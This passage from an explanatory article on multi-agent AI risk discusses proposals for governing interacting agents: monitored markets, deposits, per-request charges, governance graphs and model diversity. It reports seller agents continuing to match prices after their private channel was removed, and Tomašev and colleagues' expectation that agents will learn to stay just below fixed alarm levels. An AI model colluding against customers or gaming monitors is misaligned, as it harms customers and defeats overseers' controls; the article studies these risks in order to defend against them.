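The new method in each row matters because agents might continue an old behaviour out of habit. The groups in the *Science Advances* study would probably fail even an easier test, in which researchers switch most of the agents to the other opinion. According to the study's formula, the rest would tend to follow instead of restoring the original opinion.

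However, a group can do harm without a collective goal. Customers lose as much from high prices whether the sellers form one agent or each respond to the same incentive.

### Changing the rules of interaction

Several proposals would change the conditions under which agents interact, because training each agent to serve its user better wouldn't remove the sellers' incentive to collude. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in a controlled market with monitored links to the outside world. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and agents doing risky work would leave a deposit that they lose if they misbehave. Surges in activity would trigger an automatic pause. A small charge for each interaction would discourage agents from sending huge numbers of requests. At a tenth of a cent each, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's queue experiment would have cost $2,400,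 or about $20 for each accepted job.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "governance graph" that sets out who can act, what monitors can observe and which actions carry a penalty. Rewards and penalties would make following the rules each agent's best choice, whatever its internal goals. For the sellers, the expected fine would have to exceed the gain from keeping prices high.

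These rules are hard to get right. Anthropic removed the agents' private channel, for example, but the agents continued to match prices. Hiding the public prices might stop them, but customers need to see those prices. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to learn to stay just below any fixed alarm level, so the researchers propose keeping the levels secret and changing them. They also acknowledge that many of their measures still need development.

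To keep copies from acting alike, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests using a variety of models, much as Drexler does. Imitation can sometimes be avoided more simply by having agents answer before they see what the others chose.

Operators may have little reason to adopt such limits. Puelma Touzel points out that an operator who limits coordination loses efficiency, while others bear most of the consequences if a dangerous change is missed.
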